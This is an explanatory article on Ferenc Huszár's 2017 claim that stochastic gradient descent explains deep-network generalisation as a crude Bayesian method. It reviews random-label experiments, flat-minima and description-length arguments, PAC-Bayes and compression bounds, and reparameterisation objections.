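# Ferenc Huszár on why deep networks generalise: Bayesian and flat-minima arguments

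## What puzzle was Huszár trying to explain in 2017?

A deep neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, arranged in layers. Training sets these parameters so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples, such as photographs that people have labelled "frog" or "truck". The aim is for the network to generalise, which means performing well on new examples from the same source. By the mid-2010s deep networks generalised far better than the standard theory could explain. In May 2017 the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár suggested on his blog, half in jest, that deep networks work because the usual way of training them is a crude form of Bayesian inference, which updates a probability distribution over possible models as data come in.

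Huszár is a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, where he also did his doctorate in Bayesian machine learning. He founded Reasonable, a startup that works on language models for programming. He recalls on his page that he spent three years as a data scientist and "basically slept through the deep learning revolution". He started his blog, inFERENCe, after returning to research in 2015, partly to catch up on what he had missed.

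### Model size and the generalisation gap

A loss function measures how wrong a network's output is on one example. Training loss is the average loss on the training examples, and test loss is the average loss on examples the researchers kept out of training. The generalisation gap is test loss minus training loss. In classification, researchers often count errors instead of averaging losses.

Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step picks a small random set of training examples, the minibatch $B$, computes the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on it, and moves the parameters $\theta$ a short way downhill:

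$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \tau \, \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x \in B} \nabla \mathcal{L}(x, \theta_k)$$

Here $\tau$ is the step size, or learning rate. A minibatch typically holds between 32 and 512 examples, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient on the full training set. Engineers adopted the method because these estimates take less computation than the full gradient. Whether the noise also improves generalisation is a separate question.

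Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit their training data in many different ways. These solutions give the same predictions on the training examples but can differ on any other input. The puzzle is why training should find a solution that also predicts well on new data.

Classical statistical learning theory gives an answer only for limited models. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the reasoning. It starts from the class $\mathcal{H}$ of all functions that the learner could return. If the capacity of the class is finite and the sample is large enough, then with high probability training error and true error lie close together for every function in $\mathcal{H}$ at once. The guarantee therefore covers whichever function the training happens to select. One measure of capacity is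 the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of two labels. Another is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can match pure coin flips $\sigma_i = \pm 1$ on $n$ given inputs:

$$R(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n}\left[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{\sigma_1 g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n g(x_n)}{n}\right]$$

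The guarantee weakens as capacity grows, and a neural network's capacity grows with its number of weights. For a network with dozens of parameters per training image, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Many statisticians went further and expected such a model to overfit, that is, to fit chance patterns in its sample and fail on new data. The theorems do not support that expectation, because they concern the worst case over all possible data sources, and a model without the guarantee may still do well on a particular source.

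Perhaps SGD reaches only a small part of what the architecture can express. The classical account could then still explain good generalisation, because the effective class would be small.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ruled out that approach with a simple experiment. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, with a random one. Then they trained standard image networks on these labels, using SGD with unchanged settings. They repeated the test on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The table gives their results without data augmentation, weight decay or dropout, which are the usual techniques for reducing overfitting.

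| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 82.00% | 100.0% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
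| Plain network, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

On new images, the networks did no better than random guessing, which is 10% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% accurate on ImageNet. Yet they had fitted nearly all of the meaningless labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks still reached zero training error on CIFAR-10 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random pixels. As they corrupted a larger fraction of the labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily towards 90%.

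They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can represent any function on $n$ examples of $d$ dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to about 102,000 weights, while the networks in the experiment had between 1.2 and 1.7 million.

A class that can match random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, its maximum, so the classical bound is true but uninformative. The idea of a small effective class fails as well. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, such a class would have kept the generalisation gap small, so the unavoidable failure on the test set would have meant failure on the training set too, but the networks fit the training set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and lists what an informative bound may need to use instead, including margins, norms, compression, priors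 and the geometry of the data.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) reproduced the experiment's pattern with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that places a probability distribution directly over functions, so the pattern is not peculiar to deep networks. The Gaussian process fitted noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalised reasonably well. Wilson holds that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are the wrong tools for these cases, and that older frameworks which treat some solutions as more likely than others can handle them. Gaussian processes were already a favourite model among Bayesians in 2017, so a Bayesian could have found the same behaviour in one then.

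### The post of 25 May 2017

Huszár opened *Everything that Works Works Because it's Bayesian* (2017) by criticising his fellow Bayesians. He wrote that they had arrogantly dismissed deep networks as unprincipled black boxes that were bound to overfit, had promoted models with effectively infinite numbers of parameters instead, and had been proved wrong. But they still had a "not-so-secret super-weapon": they could take an algorithm that works, reinterpret it as approximate Bayesian inference, and claim the credit. He compared Bayesians to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who assimilate everyone they meet, and listed earlier examples. Support vector machines, for instance, were "just the wrong way to train Gaussian processes". He also included a paper in which he and David Duvenaud had reinterpreted a method called herding. Deep learning as a whole had not yet been reinterpreted in this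 way.

He then interpreted Zhang and colleagues' experiment as showing that networks by themselves were the dumb, overparameterised boxes that Bayesians had always taken them for. He concluded that something in the training had to explain why they generalise, and proposed SGD. He cited work on batch size by Keskar and colleagues as evidence, and suggested that SGD steers learning towards flat minima, low points around which the loss rises only slowly as the parameters change. He also cited a comparison of optimisers by Wilson and colleagues, and acknowledged a contrary paper by Dinh and colleagues, who argued that sharp minima can generalise too.

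"We only need a small, vague claim that SGD does something Bayesian", Huszár wrote. He found one in an older argument that the parameters at a flat minimum take fewer bits to describe. The post originally also discussed Jeffreys priors, a standard way to choose a prior distribution without particular beliefs. Huszár deleted that passage after readers objected and replaced it with a note saying he had been wrong.

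Huszár suggested in his conclusion that deep learning may owe its success entirely to SGD, and that SGD may be a crude version of what he called "Bayesian occam's razor", a built-in preference for simple explanations. In the last paragraph he added that the title, the introduction and to some degree the conclusion "were meant as a provocative joke". The disclaimer doesn't cover the middle of the post, where he makes a serious claim that can be tested against evidence. He says there that deep networks generalise "not just because they are some brilliant model" but because of the details of how people optimise them.

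### What batch size and optimisers showed

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained six networks with small minibatches of 256 examples and with large ones containing 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. They trained each network from five random starting points until the loss stopped improving. With both batch sizes, the networks fitted the training data almost completely in nearly every case.

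To measure sharpness they searched a small box around the solution $x$ for the point with the highest training loss $f$, and expressed the rise as a percentage:

$$\frac{\max_{y} f(x+y) - f(x)}{1 + f(x)} \times 100$$

The box allowed each parameter $x_i$ to move by at most $\epsilon(|x_i| + 1)$. The sharpness values below are for $\epsilon = 10^{-3}$.

| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, batch of 256 | Test accuracy, batch of 10% | Sharpness, batch of 256 | Sharpness, batch of 10% |
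|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

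Small-batch training gave better test accuracy every time, and large-batch training ended in much sharper minima. Keskar and colleagues proposed that gradient noise pushes the parameters out of sharp basins until they settle in one too flat for the noise to push them out. To support this, they switched to large batches partway through small-batch training. Switching early brought no improvement, but switching later gave flat minima with good test accuracy.

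Batch size accounts for only a small part of what needs explaining, which matters for Huszár's argument. Accuracy differed by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points between small-batch and large-batch training, but the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 87% even with large batches, against 10% for guessing. An appendix to the same paper also weakens the link between flatness and generalisation. With heavy data augmentation, the two deep convolutional networks were more accurate when trained with large batches than with small ones (90.26% against 89.82% on CIFAR-10, 65.88% against 63.05% on CIFAR-100), even though the large-batch minima remained sharp.

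The setup also differs from the one Huszár described. He wrote that the effect appears "when no other form of regularisation is used", but some of the convolutional networks used dropout. And the main comparison used Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to past gradients, rather than plain SGD.

In the same month as Huszár's post, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry published a reply, *Train longer, generalize better* (2017). Larger batches mean fewer updates, so one pass through CIFAR-10 takes about 195 updates with batches of 256 but ten with batches of 5,000. A later survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), reports the counter-argument that the gap comes from the small number of updates and disappears once researchers adjust that number.

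Huszár also cited *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, by Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), as evidence. They found that adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp generalised worse than SGD even when they fitted the training data as well or better. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 7.65% for SGD and 9.60% for RMSProp, the best of the adaptive methods. This supports the view that the choice of optimiser matters, but it doesn't show that minibatch noise plays a special role. Wilson and colleagues also constructed a linear classification problem in which SGD makes no mistakes on new data, while AdaGrad, another adaptive method, puts every new example in the same class. Gradient descent on the full dataset, which has no minibatch noise, also succeeds on that problem, because both it and SGD start from zero and move only along combinations of the data points,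 so they reach the same smallest-norm solution.

### Does the credit belong to SGD?

Zhang and colleagues' results do not establish that SGD explains generalisation. They also used SGD, at the same learning rates, to train the networks that memorised random labels. When they replaced the true labels with random ones and changed nothing else, the small Inception network's generalisation gap rose from 14 to 90 percentage points. If this result shows that the architecture alone cannot explain generalisation, it shows the same about SGD. Their figures also suggest that the architecture matters, because with SGD and no explicit regularisation, Inception scored 33 points higher on the true test set than the plain three-layer network.

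Zhang and colleagues themselves suggested looking at SGD as an implicit regulariser, using linear models as an illustration, but they were cautious about the idea. On the MNIST digits, preprocessing the images halved the test error of a minimum-norm solution from 1.2% to 0.6% while the norm rose from about 220 to 390, so a small norm did not predict good generalisation. In linear models, the curvature is also the same at every global minimum, so flatness cannot be used to identify the minima that generalise well.

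Separating the causes takes an experiment that changes the optimiser and leaves the rest alone. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed the minibatch noise. Their baseline was a ResNet-18, a standard image network, which reached 95.70% on CIFAR-10 with SGD and batches of 128. With the same settings and the gradient of all 50,000 images at every step, accuracy fell to 75.42%. They then closed the difference in stages:

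- Training for 3,000 steps instead of 300, with a gentler learning-rate schedule, gave 87.36%.
- Gradient clipping, which shortens any update whose gradient is too large, gave 93.85%.
- An explicit penalty on gradient size, together with a doubled learning rate, gave 95.54%, and computing the penalty over smaller blocks of images gave 95.68%.

For each fixed block of images, the penalty adds the squared length of the gradient to the loss. Earlier theoretical work had derived this term as an approximate description of what minibatch SGD does implicitly. The result therefore shows that noise is not necessary, though the bias it normally produces may still be useful. But even before the penalty was added, clipping and longer training had brought the network within two points of SGD.

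These runs still flipped and cropped the images at random. To remove that randomness as well, Geiping and colleagues prepared ten altered copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged set. Without augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% at its default settings and 90.07% after retuning. The full-batch procedure is far slower than SGD and the tests cover only image classifiers, but the results are a counterexample to the claim that networks generalise only because of minibatch noise.

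Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, went further and removed the optimiser. They drew network parameters at random, kept only the draws that classified every training image correctly, and compared these networks with ones trained by SGD. The method requires so much computation that it works only on tiny problems. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, the randomly drawn networks averaged about 83% on new images, far above the 50% expected from guessing. SGD with a suitable starting point reached 96.3%. Wider networks improved under SGD but hardly at all under random drawing, so Peleg and Hein attributed that gain to the optimiser. Greater depth hurt both about equally, which they attributed to the architecture. On this small task, a good part of the generalisation arose without any gradient steps, and SGD added substantially to it.

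## In what sense could SGD be Bayesian?

SGD produces a single setting of a network's parameters, whereas Bayesian inference produces a probability distribution over all settings. The claim that SGD is Bayesian can therefore mean several things. SGD might sample from the distribution that Bayesian inference would give. It might merely favour regions of parameter space that score well on a Bayesian measure called the evidence. Even if it does neither, Bayesian mathematics could still bound the error of the networks it produces.

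Bayesian inference starts from a prior $P(\theta)$, a distribution over parameters that the modeller fixes before seeing the data. The likelihood $P(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives to the training labels $D$. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

$$P(\theta \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(D)}, \qquad P(D) = \int P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)\,d\theta$$

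The denominator $P(D)$, called the evidence, is the probability a model gives the data, averaged over its parameters under the prior. In this Bayesian form of Occam's razor, a model that fits the data only in a tiny part of the parameter range its prior covers has low evidence, even if its best fit is perfect.

### Fewer bits at a flat minimum

In *Everything that Works Works Because it's Bayesian*, Huszár credits his main argument to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) and, before them, to Hinton and van Camp (1993). It rests on the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and the data. Rounding the parameters shortens the model's description. It barely changes the loss at a flat minimum, where many neighbouring parameter values give almost the same loss, but raises it at a sharp one.

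Suppose a single parameter has loss $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. If a rise of $\epsilon$ in the loss is acceptable, any value within $\sqrt{2\epsilon/h}$ of the minimum will do. For $\epsilon = 0.005$, this half-width is 0.1 when $h = 1$ and 0.001 when $h = 10{,}000$. The parameter must therefore be specified 100 times more precisely at the sharper minimum, which takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ more bits for each such parameter.

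The evidence gives the same figure. The Laplace approximation treats the log of likelihood times prior as a quadratic around its peak $\hat\theta$, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one. For $p$ parameters the result is

$$\ln P(D) \approx \ln P(D \mid \hat\theta) + \ln P(\hat\theta) + \frac{p}{2}\ln 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\ln\det H$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the negative log. With one parameter, $\det H$ is simply $h$. Raising it from 1 to 10,000 lowers the log evidence by $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 10{,}000 \approx 4.6$ nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and 4.6 nats are 6.6 bits.

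So flat minima do have a Bayesian advantage, other things being equal. But this calculation doesn't explain why SGD would find them, and earlier researchers did not rely on ordinary training to find them. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) recount in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that Hinton and van Camp added a description-length penalty to the training error, and that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed an algorithm to search for large regions of low error. Huszár suggested that plain SGD has a similar effect without a special objective.

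### Evidence and minibatch noise

Five months after Huszár's post, Smith and Le (2017) made this suggestion more precise in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They first repeated the random-label experiment on a model small enough to compute the evidence. They used logistic regression, a linear classifier, with 785 parameters and trained it on 800 images of the digits 0 and 1. The model memorised random labels perfectly, but it also classified new images well when trained on true labels.

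They compared the classifier with a null model that gives every label equal probability. For $N$ training labels in two classes, the log evidence ratio in favour of the null model is

$$E = C(\hat\theta) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda} - N\ln 2$$

Here $C$ is the training loss including a penalty on large weights, $\lambda$ is the strength of that penalty, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. A negative $E$ favours the classifier. With random labels, $E$ stayed positive at every penalty strength. With true labels, it fell below zero over a middle range of strengths. $E$ and the test loss were lowest at the same strength, although Smith and Le computed $E$ from training data alone.

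This is a weaker answer to Zhang and colleagues because, when the penalty was weak, $E$ was large and positive for the true labels too, even though the classifier was accurate on new images. Its predictions were overconfident, which raised the test loss. So the evidence tracked test loss but did not explain why a barely regularised model was accurate, which was the original puzzle.

Smith and Le then turned to SGD. They modelled its steps as a continuous downhill motion with random fluctuations of scale

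$$g \approx \frac{\tau N}{|B|}$$

where $\tau$ is the learning rate and $|B|$ the batch size. They argued that the gradient draws the parameters towards deep minima while the noise pushes them towards broad ones, so an intermediate noise level should give the best balance and the highest evidence. If the best $g$ is fixed, the best batch size must be proportional to both the learning rate and the training-set size.

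Smith and Le tested this on a network with 800 hidden units, trained on MNIST digits. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew linearly with the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and linearly with the number of training images once there were more than about 20,000. The rule is useful because engineers can raise the learning rate and the batch size together without losing accuracy. It is weaker as evidence for a Bayesian account, since it follows from the formula for $g$ regardless of why one noise level works best. They did not compute the evidence for the network's minima. They also found that a penalty on large weights considerably reduced the gap between small-batch and full-batch training.

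An appendix to the same paper describes a procedure that would sample exactly from the posterior. It adds Gaussian noise of the right fixed size, equal in all directions, to the full gradient and takes very small steps for a very long time. The parameters then visit each point with a probability proportional to the posterior, and the basin around each minimum in proportion to its evidence. Minibatch noise varies in strength with direction and changes as the parameters move, so SGD has no general guarantee of sampling from the posterior. The idea that it still favours high-evidence minima rests on its resemblance to this procedure and on Keskar and colleagues' measurements.

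### PAC-Bayes bounds and flatness

A guarantee on test error needs no theory of how SGD moves. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the error of a network whose parameters come at random from a distribution $Q$. Let $\hat e(Q)$ be the average training error of such networks and $e(Q)$ their average error on new data. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $m$ training examples, every $Q$ satisfies

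$$e(Q) \le \hat e(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + \ln(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}$$

- $P$ is a prior over the parameters, which the analyst must fix without looking at the training data.
- $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. It is the number of nats needed to specify a draw from $Q$ to someone who knows only $P$.
- $\ln(m/\delta)$ is the price of confidence, and it is usually small.
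- The denominator makes the bound tighter as the number of examples grows.

Researchers call $Q$ the posterior, but it doesn't have to come from Bayes' theorem. The prior doesn't have to be correct either, because a poor prior makes the bound looser but still valid.

Flatness matters because it allows $Q$ to be wide. Suppose that for one parameter $P$ is a Gaussian with variance $v$ around the initial value $\theta_0$, and $Q$ is a Gaussian with variance $s$ around the trained value $\theta$. Then

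$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{s}{v} - 1 + \frac{(\theta-\theta_0)^2}{v} + \ln\frac{v}{s}\right]$$

Noise of variance $s$ raises the average loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}hs$. If $h$ goes from 1 to 10,000, $s$ must shrink by a factor of 10,000 to keep this rise fixed, and the last term then grows by 4.6 nats, which is the 6.6 bits from the description-length argument. The first term also changes, but by at most half a nat when $Q$ is narrower than $P$.

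The $Q$ that minimises the average negative log likelihood plus $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the Bayesian posterior, and the minimum is exactly $-\ln P(D)$, where $P(D)$ is the evidence. Germain and colleagues showed in 2016 that maximising the evidence minimises a PAC-Bayes bound.

Dziugaite and Roy applied this in March 2017, two months before Huszár's post, which does not mention PAC-Bayes. They trained networks with SGD on 55,000 images to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then placed a Gaussian around the trained weights and adjusted its centre and widths by gradient descent to minimise the bound. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random starting weights. Each bound in the table holds with probability 96.5%.

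| Hidden layers | Parameters | Test error, SGD network | Test error, random draws from $Q$ | KL (nats) | Bound on error of random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Three of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | 135.2% |

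A bound above 100% is uninformative, as it should be for random labels. For true labels the bounds are informative, even though the networks have far more parameters than training images. For comparison, a thousand directions with the 10,000-fold increase in curvature from the example above would add about 4,600 nats, nearly doubling the total in the first row.

The bounds are still about five to six times the actual error, and they apply to randomly perturbed networks, not to the one SGD returned. The bounds do show that the SGD solutions lay close to large regions of low error. Dziugaite and Roy left open whether SGD is the reason training reaches such regions.

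### Tighter bounds through compression

Later work obtained tighter bounds by measuring how far a trained network can be compressed. For a single network $h$ from a countable set, let $R(h)$ be the expected loss, $\hat R(h)$ the training loss and $\Delta$ the length of the interval over which the loss ranges. The chance that the following limit on the generalisation gap fails is at most $\delta$:

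$$R(h) - \hat R(h) \le \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. If the prior gives a network a weight of about $2^{-k}$ when its compressed file has $k$ bits, then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about $0.69k$. A small file and a low training loss together guarantee good performance.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first informative guarantees for networks of practical size, but described them as "far from tight". Its goal was an effective size of 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size it had achieved. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the formula would then guarantee a generalisation gap of at most about 26 percentage points, for a network whose actual gap was 20. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reported much better compression and argued that compression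 alone can explain many of the ways networks generalise. On CIFAR-10, it guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% with 95% probability.

Language models need a different version, because the words in a text are not independent samples. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bounded the average loss per token, a token being a word or part of one. They used the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, at points in training with about 20 tokens per parameter. In their worked example, with each parameter stored in three bits, four terms add up to a gap of at most 1.8 nats per token:

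- 1.2 nats come from the size of the compressed model, multiplied by the loss of random guessing.
- 0.47 nats come from smoothing, which mixes a little random guessing into the predictions so that no token can have an unlimited loss.
- 0.1 nats come from the accuracy lost in rounding the parameters.
- 0.03 nats come from the variation of the loss between tokens.

The training loss is about 2 nats, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing among 50,000 tokens. The guarantee applies to new draws of each next token in the contexts of the training text, which is weaker than a guarantee for new documents.

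*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest bounds for billion-parameter language models. Its method describes a model through its training instead of its parameters. At each step the model, called the student, generates candidate batches of text from a known random seed. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects one batch, and the student trains on it. Anyone who has the seed and the list of selections can rebuild the student. Each selection takes few bits when the two models nearly agree, and the total comes to about one bit per parameter. At that rate, the two largest terms in the worked example above would fall from about 1.7 nats to 0.6. The bounds beat those based on four-bit rounding, even assuming the rounding does no damage, and they tighten as models grow.

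Two later papers extend these guarantees. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models trained further with automatically checked rewards, and compresses only the change this further training makes to the parameters. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers language models that grade other outputs, and uses a sharper form of the PAC-Bayes inequality.

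Wilson, who had reproduced the random-label results with a Gaussian process, takes such bounds to mean that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation. He explains the behaviour through soft inductive biases, which are preferences for some solutions that do not rule out the others. His example is a polynomial of very high order with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits a straight line to points on a line, but it can also fit pure noise. He argues that in large networks, flat and compressible solutions take up so much more volume than bad ones that almost any training method will find them.

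That argument supports using Bayesian tools but weakens the case that SGD is itself Bayesian. A PAC-Bayes or compression bound holds however the network was found, even by guessing parameters until some fit the data, so a tight bound isn't evidence that SGD acts like Bayesian inference. The bound also doesn't explain why training finds compressible networks. Wilson calls larger models' stronger bias toward compressible solutions "a fascinating open question". The language-model results bear on Huszár's puzzle only indirectly, because a model with 20 training tokens per parameter isn't overparameterised in the way his image networks were.

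### Does SGD sample from the posterior?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two distributions. They treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to a small test set, usually 100 images. With two classes, that leaves $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, functions that fit the training data. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starting points and counted how often each function appeared. For the Bayesian distribution, they sampled functions from the posterior of a Gaussian process whose prior matches that of a randomly initialised network in the limit of infinite width.

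In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned to tell odd from even digits on 10,000 MNIST images. The 913 functions found in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. In each case, a few tens of functions held 90% of the probability, and a function's two probabilities typically agreed within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on images of clothing, and with a recurrent network on film reviews.

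Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser". If SGD mostly returns functions in proportion to their posterior probability, it adds little bias of its own, and networks generalise mainly because of the prior, which depends on the architecture and the distribution of starting weights. Huszár had drawn the opposite conclusion from his Bayesian connection, using it to explain why SGD is responsible for generalisation.

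The optimiser still affected the results in their experiments. With Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate then reduced it to 2.14%. The match was also much worse when they randomised 20% of the training labels. Functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian-process draws, but only 24.3% of the trained networks. The average error was 5.8% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for the networks.

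Critics object that the Gaussian process predicts worse than the network, so a resemblance to it cannot explain why the network works so well. Mingard and colleagues' figures are mixed. On the MNIST task, the Gaussian process had a slightly lower average error, 1.61% against 1.88% for SGD. On a small set of radar measurements of the ionosphere, its error was higher, 5.41% against 4.59% for Adam. The objection is stronger on harder problems. A standard Gaussian process compares inputs by a fixed measure of similarity, whereas a network learns its own, and Wilson regards this as largely what sets neural networks apart. That ability can make little difference on two-class tasks with test sets of 50 or 100 examples, so the close match may not extend to the networks that Huszár wanted to explain.

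An exact result exists for a simpler case. Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, studied linear models with more parameters than training examples. They trained a Gaussian distribution over the weights, starting from the prior, to minimise the average training loss, with no term to keep it near the prior. In regression, whenever gradient descent reaches a global minimum, it ends at the distribution $q$ that solves

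$$\min_q \; W_2^2(q, p) \quad \text{among all } q \text{ that minimise the average training loss}$$

where $p$ is the prior and $W_2$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by balancing fit against distance from the prior. The standard form measures distance with the KL divergence and keeps some uncertainty at the training points. Here the uncertainty disappears at those points and returns to that of the prior in directions on which the data have no bearing.

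Ordinary SGD trains one set of weights, not a Gaussian distribution over them. If the Gaussian shrinks to a single point, the theorem reduces to the smallest-norm result for linear models, with distance measured from the starting weights instead of zero. Neither version needs minibatch noise, so the preference comes from the starting point and the geometry of the model.

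## Can flatness explain generalisation?

The description-length argument treats flatness as a property of what a network has learned. Two months before Huszár's post, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that flatness depends on how the network is parameterised, while generalisation depends only on the function it computes. By January 2018 Huszár had accepted their argument and was looking for something better than flatness.

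### Sharp and flat versions of one function

Many networks use rectified linear units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative inputs into zero. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the weights out of it by $\alpha$ does not change the network's output for any input.

The smallest example has one hidden unit, with weight $w_1$ going in and $w_2$ coming out, and one training example with input 1 and target 1. For positive $w_1$ the loss is

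$$L(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$$

Every point on the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$ has zero loss and gives the same function. The Hessian at such a point is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1 \\ 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 0 and $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The larger eigenvalue is 2 at the point (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The second minimum is fifty times sharper, yet no test set could tell the two networks apart.

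Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of a rectified network with a non-zero Hessian can be rescaled into an equivalent minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is as large as one likes. Measuring flatness by volume fails for a different reason, which is that the low-loss region around every minimum has infinite volume. In the example, this region is an endless strip along the curve. Keskar and colleagues' measure also fails when the search covers the full parameter space, because rescaling can bring $w_1$ so close to zero that the search reaches a network with constant output.

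Rescaling alone cannot make a minimum arbitrarily flat, because $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ never falls below 2 on the curve. Doing so requires a change of coordinates, such as weight normalisation, which engineers use in practice. It represents a weight vector by its length and a separate vector $v$ that determines only its direction. Making $v$ 100 times longer changes no prediction but divides the curvature with respect to $v$ by 10,000.

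One reply is that SGD may never visit the artificially sharp points. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, a gradient step of size $\tau$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \tau h$, so the distance grows if $\tau h$ is above 2. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at (1, 1), where $\tau h = 0.2$, but not at (10, 0.1), where $\tau h \approx 10$. Dinh and colleagues acknowledged that, among the minima researchers find in practice, those that generalise well tend to be flatter.

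In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate With Generalization* (2021), Zhang, Reid and colleagues tried the rescaling on a small network trained to classify MNIST digits. They applied it with $\alpha = 5.9$ at epoch 639, long after the network had fitted the training data. Sharpness jumped but fell quickly as training continued, and the network returned to almost the same function.

A Bayesian can also reply that the evidence, unlike the Hessian, does not depend on the parametrisation. If a weight is recorded in units 100 times as large, the curvature rises by a factor of 10,000, which lowers the log evidence in the Laplace approximation by 4.6 nats. But the prior spreads the same probability over a range 100 times narrower, so its density rises by a factor of 100, which adds the 4.6 nats back. The full evidence integral is unchanged under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates,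 provided the prior is transformed to the new coordinates too.

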